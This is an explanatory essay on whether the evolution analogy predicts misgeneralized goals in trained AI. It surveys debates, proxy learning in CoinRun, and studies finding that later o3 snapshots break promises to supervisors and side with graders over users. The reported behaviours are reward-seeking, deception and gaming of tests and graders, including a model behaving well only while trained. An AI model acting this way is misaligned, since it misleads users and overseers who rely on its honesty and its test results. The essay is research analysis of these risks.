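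Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, doubts that limiting family size departs from what evolution selected for. Sex alone was never enough to produce surviving descendants, because a newborn dies within days unless somebody wants to keep it alive. People therefore also evolved desires to have children and to look after them, and most still have both. In a 2022 survey that Sotala cites, only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any.

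People limited their families before modern contraception too. Anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family. Foragers generally have fewer children than farmers, because small children are a burden when moving from place to place, while farmers can put children to work. Sotala concludes that selection gave people many desires and a way of weighing them according to circumstances. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is now returning people to forager habits. If so, people still weigh their desires as they always have.

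This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's story in *AGI Ruin*, where people served fitness until contraception suddenly arrived. But it does not show that small families serve fitness now. A forager who abandoned a baby she could not carry may have saved the older child she was already carrying. The Swedish parents faced no such choice, and limiting their families left them with fewer descendants. When an old way of weighing desires gives a different result in new surroundings, people are executing an adaptation in Tooby and Cosmides's sense.

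### What did selection select for?

Sotala also objects to the premise that evolution selected for fitness. On this view, evolution selects for the trait itself, and fitness only measures how strongly selection favours it. For example, a breeder who likes pale moths might own 100 moths whose colour depends on a single gene with a light and a dark variant. Each moth has two copies of the gene. The breeder lets every moth that looks pale enough reproduce, and each of these moths passes on 100 copies.

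| Gene copies in the moth | Moths | Moths that breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The light variant began with 120 copies (two in each of 36 moths and one in each of 48), so its fitness is 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45. The dark variant began with 80 copies, so its fitness is 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5. The light variant's share of all copies rises from 60% to 67.5%. The breeder cared only about colour and may never have heard of fitness, but whichever variant the breeder chose would have had the higher fitness.

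In nature the favoured trait also keeps changing. Pale peppered moths were common in England until soot blackened the cities and made dark moths harder for birds to see. Pale moths took over again once the air was cleaner. Some bacteria benefit from making a poison and its antidote while their rivals have no defence, but this becomes a disadvantage once all the survivors are immune. Sotala infers that we shouldn't expect evolved minds to aim at fitness, because selection never favoured the same thing for long enough. We should instead expect them to aim at the particular things that selection favoured, such as keeping their children alive, and they mostly do.

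In a long reply, a commenter accepts most of this biology, including that "fitness" is loose shorthand, but still defends the comparison with AI. The commenter argues that a breeder picks a colour and arranges the moths' surroundings so that this colour wins, whereas when birds do the selecting in the wild, the surroundings come first and determine which colour wins. Pale moths, dark moths and then pale moths again all spread because they survived and reproduced better. This seems right, and it makes reproduction a more natural description of what evolution selected for than any list of colours.

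Both sides also agree that people have kept their old drives. The argument requires only that old drives have new consequences. A drive that doesn't specify a method can suddenly lead to behaviour that no ancestor showed. For nearly all of history, nobody could wipe out a disease. Then, within a few generations, people built vaccine factories and international health bodies and eradicated smallpox, out of curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, all of which are ancient.

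Sotala accepts the weaker claim that a drive may stop producing its original result when conditions change, and that nobody knows in advance by how much. But Sotala rejects the stronger claim that human history shows behaviour changing until its original purpose is unrecognizable, since most people still want children and look after them. The critic replied that the argument had only ever needed the weaker claim. That claim is enough to justify a warning, but not a forecast that AI will go badly wrong by default.

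### Counting people or asking what they want

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that human evolution is a success, judged by the number of copies of human genes. If a typical species of great ape scores 1 on this measure, humans score more than 10,000. On this view, the use of condoms is a minor detail in a design that works. Cannell would count it as a real failure if a species became so intelligent that it stopped reproducing and died out, but archaeologists have found no ruins left by such a species.

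A commenter, TekhneMakre, objected that selection favours variants that become more common relative to their rivals, not large numbers as such. A variant that gives its carriers slightly more children than their neighbours will spread through the species, even if every copy of it slightly reduces everyone's number of children and the species dies out as a result. A variant with the opposite effects will disappear, although it would have made the species more numerous. Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and species, and that organisms have evolved defences against such selfish genes. TekhneMakre replied that almost all the selection that shaped humans happened within the species. Most of the traits at issue here probably did arise that way.

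Cannell's larger point doesn't depend on the exact measure, since people are not extinct. But population growth is poor evidence about what people want. Technology helps with almost any goal, so people who didn't care at all about their genes might still multiply for a while after inventing farming and medicine.

Soares used a different test in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). People regularly give up fitness for other things they value, and Soares argues that if an AI cared about good outcomes only the way people care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good. The large human population doesn't refute this argument, because Soares is asking what people would do with much more power than they have now.

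Cannell and TekhneMakre continued their argument in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre pointed out that few men want to donate sperm, although it is an easy way to have many children, and that many couples who could raise a child avoid conceiving one. TekhneMakre added that people recoil from the idea of a world populated only by copies of themselves. Cannell replied that some men do go to great lengths to father children by donation, even committing crimes, and that in many species most individuals leave no offspring anyway. Cannell thought it didn't matter whether someone died young or chose to be childless, but TekhneMakre considered the distinction crucial because only the choice reveals a goal.

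TekhneMakre changed position in part during the dialogue, giving up the word "misaligned" for this case because evolution has no long-term plans or wishes that people could go against. TekhneMakre still held that a process can select hard for one thing and produce a planner that pursues another. Cannell said that only the record so far is evidence, so he would not count predictions that people will one day abandon their DNA. TekhneMakre answered that people's stated intentions are part of that record.

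Cannell also says the reassuring reading depends on averaging over a vast human population, in which people who want many children make up for those who want none. A single AI that suddenly took over the world would have nobody to balance it. Cannell compares this to one medieval person gaining powerful magic, estimates a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness, and considers the remaining risk of disaster high.

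## Does the comparison carry over to the training of AI?

The argument about AI works only if training resembles natural selection. Hubinger and colleagues treated natural selection as the training algorithm and the human brain as the trained model. Some critics instead treat a single lifetime as the training. They compare it to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward.

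| In AI training | If evolution is the training | If a lifetime is the training |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | natural selection | learning in the brain |
| Score or reward | inclusive genetic fitness | signals from reward circuitry |
| What training adjusts | genes | connections between brain cells |
| Trained model | a human brain | a person with learned tastes |

If a person's lifetime corresponds to training, genes correspond to the code that developers write before training starts. Genes lay out the brain and influence which experiences feel good, but people learn most of what they know, and acquire many of their wants, after birth.

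Reward learning is then enough to explain a love of ice cream. A child eats some, the reward circuitry responds, and the child wants more. Anyone who knew which foods brought reward could have predicted this. The learning worked as it should. In terms of fitness, the fault is in the reward signal, which favours sugar and fat even where calories are plentiful.

The two versions of the comparison lead to different advice for developers. If training is like evolution, developers could choose exactly the right score and still get a model with some other goal. If it is like a single lifetime, they should avoid rewarding bad actions. When one critic of Yudkowsky made this second point, a reader asked whether the proposal was just to use the true reward function. That would help, but nobody knows how to write one. Developers often use a second model to supply the reward, and they don't know everything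 it will reward.

### A fresh training run

The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that modern people are a fresh training run in a new environment, rather than a system that evolution trained on the savannah and then deployed in cities. Every baby starts with a new brain and learns from the surroundings it is born into. A deployed AI, by contrast, applies the parameters from its training to new inputs. Two learners raised on different data should differ more than one learner does when its surroundings change. If so, the human record makes trained systems look less stable than they are.

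Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a generation, at two per second for twenty years. Selection then makes one small change to the mix of genes, and death erases whatever people learned but did not pass on through culture. No sensible AI developer would divide the learning this way. Pope compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who fit landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other manufacturers can learn almost nothing about their own cars from this.

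Critics answer that this explains the human failure but doesn't remove it. If a learner's goals depend heavily on the data and conditions of its training, developers have reason to worry, because they keep changing both. An AI agent might also keep learning after release. Its developers would then have chosen the mechanism that gives rewards but not the individual rewards, which is roughly how evolution shaped humans. They could avoid this by recording what the agent encounters, checking the records, and retraining it in batches.

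Pope's distinction weakens the human case as a basis for predicting how trained AI will behave, because humans, unlike the maze agent with the red doors, are not an example of a trained system changing its behaviour on release. The human case still shows that selection can build a learner that ends up wanting something other than what it was selected for.

### Did evolution have the right goal to reward?

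Pope also argues that evolution could not have rewarded a desire for fitness, because no ancestor had the concept. Selection could attach reward only to things ancestors could sense or learn to recognize, such as sweetness or a smiling baby. Those rewards were very unlikely to also make people value fitness once biologists had described it. Language models, by contrast, learn from human writing, so they are likely to have concepts of honesty and harm while training is still shaping what they do.

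The usual answer is Soares's point that people who understand fitness still don't adopt it as a goal. This shows that understanding a goal is not enough to make someone want it, so an AI could also understand what its developers want and not care. But it is weak evidence about training, because biologists described fitness only recently and selection has had very little time to act on people who understand it.

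The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a better test in 2023, a thought experiment in which selection continues for thousands of generations on humans who already understand fitness. Some people might come to want fitness for its own sake. Others might love children so much that they had as many as possible and never thought about genes. A third group might want something else, such as power once the selection ended, and raise large families only as a way to get it. If people in all three groups left equally many descendants, selection would not favor one group over another.

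When a model has the concept of honesty, training has something useful to reward, which is an advantage over evolution. But the reward alone does not guarantee that the model will value honesty rather than something else that produces the same answers.

### Breeding

Developers check the results of training and change course, which natural selection does not do. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, therefore argued in 2022 that animal breeding would be a closer comparison. He thought that humans bred for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction would plausibly have both traits across the range of behaviour that humans show today. If the friendliest and cleverest of them kept running the breeding programme with care, it might fail only once it produced abilities far beyond any human's.

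Selective breeding describes how companies train chatbots better than natural selection does, and it makes disaster look less like the default. The comparison is less reassuring about AI with abilities far beyond its developers', as Christiano acknowledges in his own version. Breeders also have an advantage that AI developers may lack. A dog doesn't know it is being bred, so it can't behave well merely to be chosen, but a capable AI may know it is in training and behave well for that reason.

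Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, has objected that the analogy with evolution is no substitute for evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, without relying on evolution, that gradient descent tends to pick up whatever most easily improves behaviour. But that is a prediction about AI systems, and researchers can now test such predictions directly.

### Coins, hospitals and hitchhikers

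In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a simple video game. Training rewarded the agent for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. An earlier system for detecting pneumonia had learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, rather than signs of the disease. Both are real examples of the red-door problem, and they show that training can teach a system a proxy. However, running to the right is more like a habit than a plan, and neither system understood that it was in training.

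The resemblance between training and selection extends to the arithmetic. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* uses the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads. In its simplest form, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z̄ is the average level of the trait, w is fitness (or, in training, how strongly the process favours an output), w̄ is its average, and Cov(w, z) measures how far the two rise and fall together. Suppose half of a model's answers begin with a compliment. Those answers have w = 6 and the rest have w = 4, so w̄ = 5. The covariance is 0.5, and 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1, so the share of answers with compliments rises from 50% to 60%. The increase is the same whether the compliments caused the higher w or merely tended to come with better answers.

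*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a test of this in a small artificial system. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, and the researchers varied how an unrelated trait correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation closely matched the changes. If no action showed the trait, its frequency could not change.

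That last result supports Pope's point about concepts, since selection can't strengthen a desire that nobody has. It also gives some cause for concern, because language models can learn what a grader is, just as they can learn what honesty is, and training may therefore strengthen a tendency to work out what the grader wants.

### Models that follow their grader

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, such a model behaves exactly like one that cares about their intentions. The researchers distinguished the two kinds of model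 by changing what models believed.

The researchers took two copies of the same model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, academic papers and company style guides. In one copy's documents, for example, OpenAI's grader scores one way of building a list in the programming language Python higher, while users prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed the two. None of the documents described an AI acting on this information, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each copy used a given style.

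The design needs the grader and users to disagree. In early tests where they didn't, models that learned one party's preference often inferred that other parties shared it, so a change of style didn't reveal whom they were trying to please. To check the improved method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

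They then applied it to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability, with no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users and OpenAI's leadership. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

In a further test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish its task without it. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 trials.

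| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The 9% is more revealing, because the model kept its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though the same documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports the same pattern in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

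Training a model to cheat on its tests strengthened the effect. One such model shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. A second model, which had not learned to cheat as thoroughly, changed much less. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on its model Claude Fable 5, where weakening the model's internal representation of its grader changed its behaviour and reduced the reward it earned in training.

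This evidence comes from particular models, mostly on programming tasks, and the o3 snapshots are not the product that OpenAI released. As a side effect, both sets of invented documents made the early snapshot break fewer promises, probably because they made honesty more salient. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

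### An organism that does pursue fitness

The o3 results fit badly with the ice cream example. People kept their taste for sugar after it stopped serving fitness. A reward-seeking model is more like a creature that would give up sweets as soon as they did harm, the kind Yudkowsky said evolution had not produced. If such a model flatters users to get a higher score from its grader, it should stop once it learns that flattery lowers the score.

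Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the connection explicit by treating reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that do as well as possible under training's own selection. It says these motives are far from certain to arise, and that developers can sometimes make good motives almost as successful. In one method, inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that a shortcut is acceptable in this case, so that taking it does not teach the model to disobey.

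The usual remedy for a learned proxy is to vary the training, such as by adding blue doors to the maze. This may not work on a model that works out what its grader will reward, because it can adjust to the change. *Physics of RL* suggests that variety could make matters worse, because a habit that earns reward in one kind of task may be useless in the next, while working out what the grader will reward helps in all of them. A simple mathematical model in the paper supports this hypothesis by showing that enough extra variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out rarer.

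Large models may behave differently, and researchers have begun to develop ways to find out. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It proposes using these measurements to test the verbal arguments that still dominate the subject.

A model that sought its grader's approval would still not be what its developers wanted. This would be a failure of outer alignment, as it is with chatbots that learn to flatter. If the grader makes mistakes, the model has reason to produce work that looks right even when it is wrong. If no grader is present, it has no reason to behave as the developers intended. The model may also do very well on safety tests, because those have graders too.

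Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. The second kind would be like the people in Carlsmith's thought experiment who raise large families only until the selection ends.
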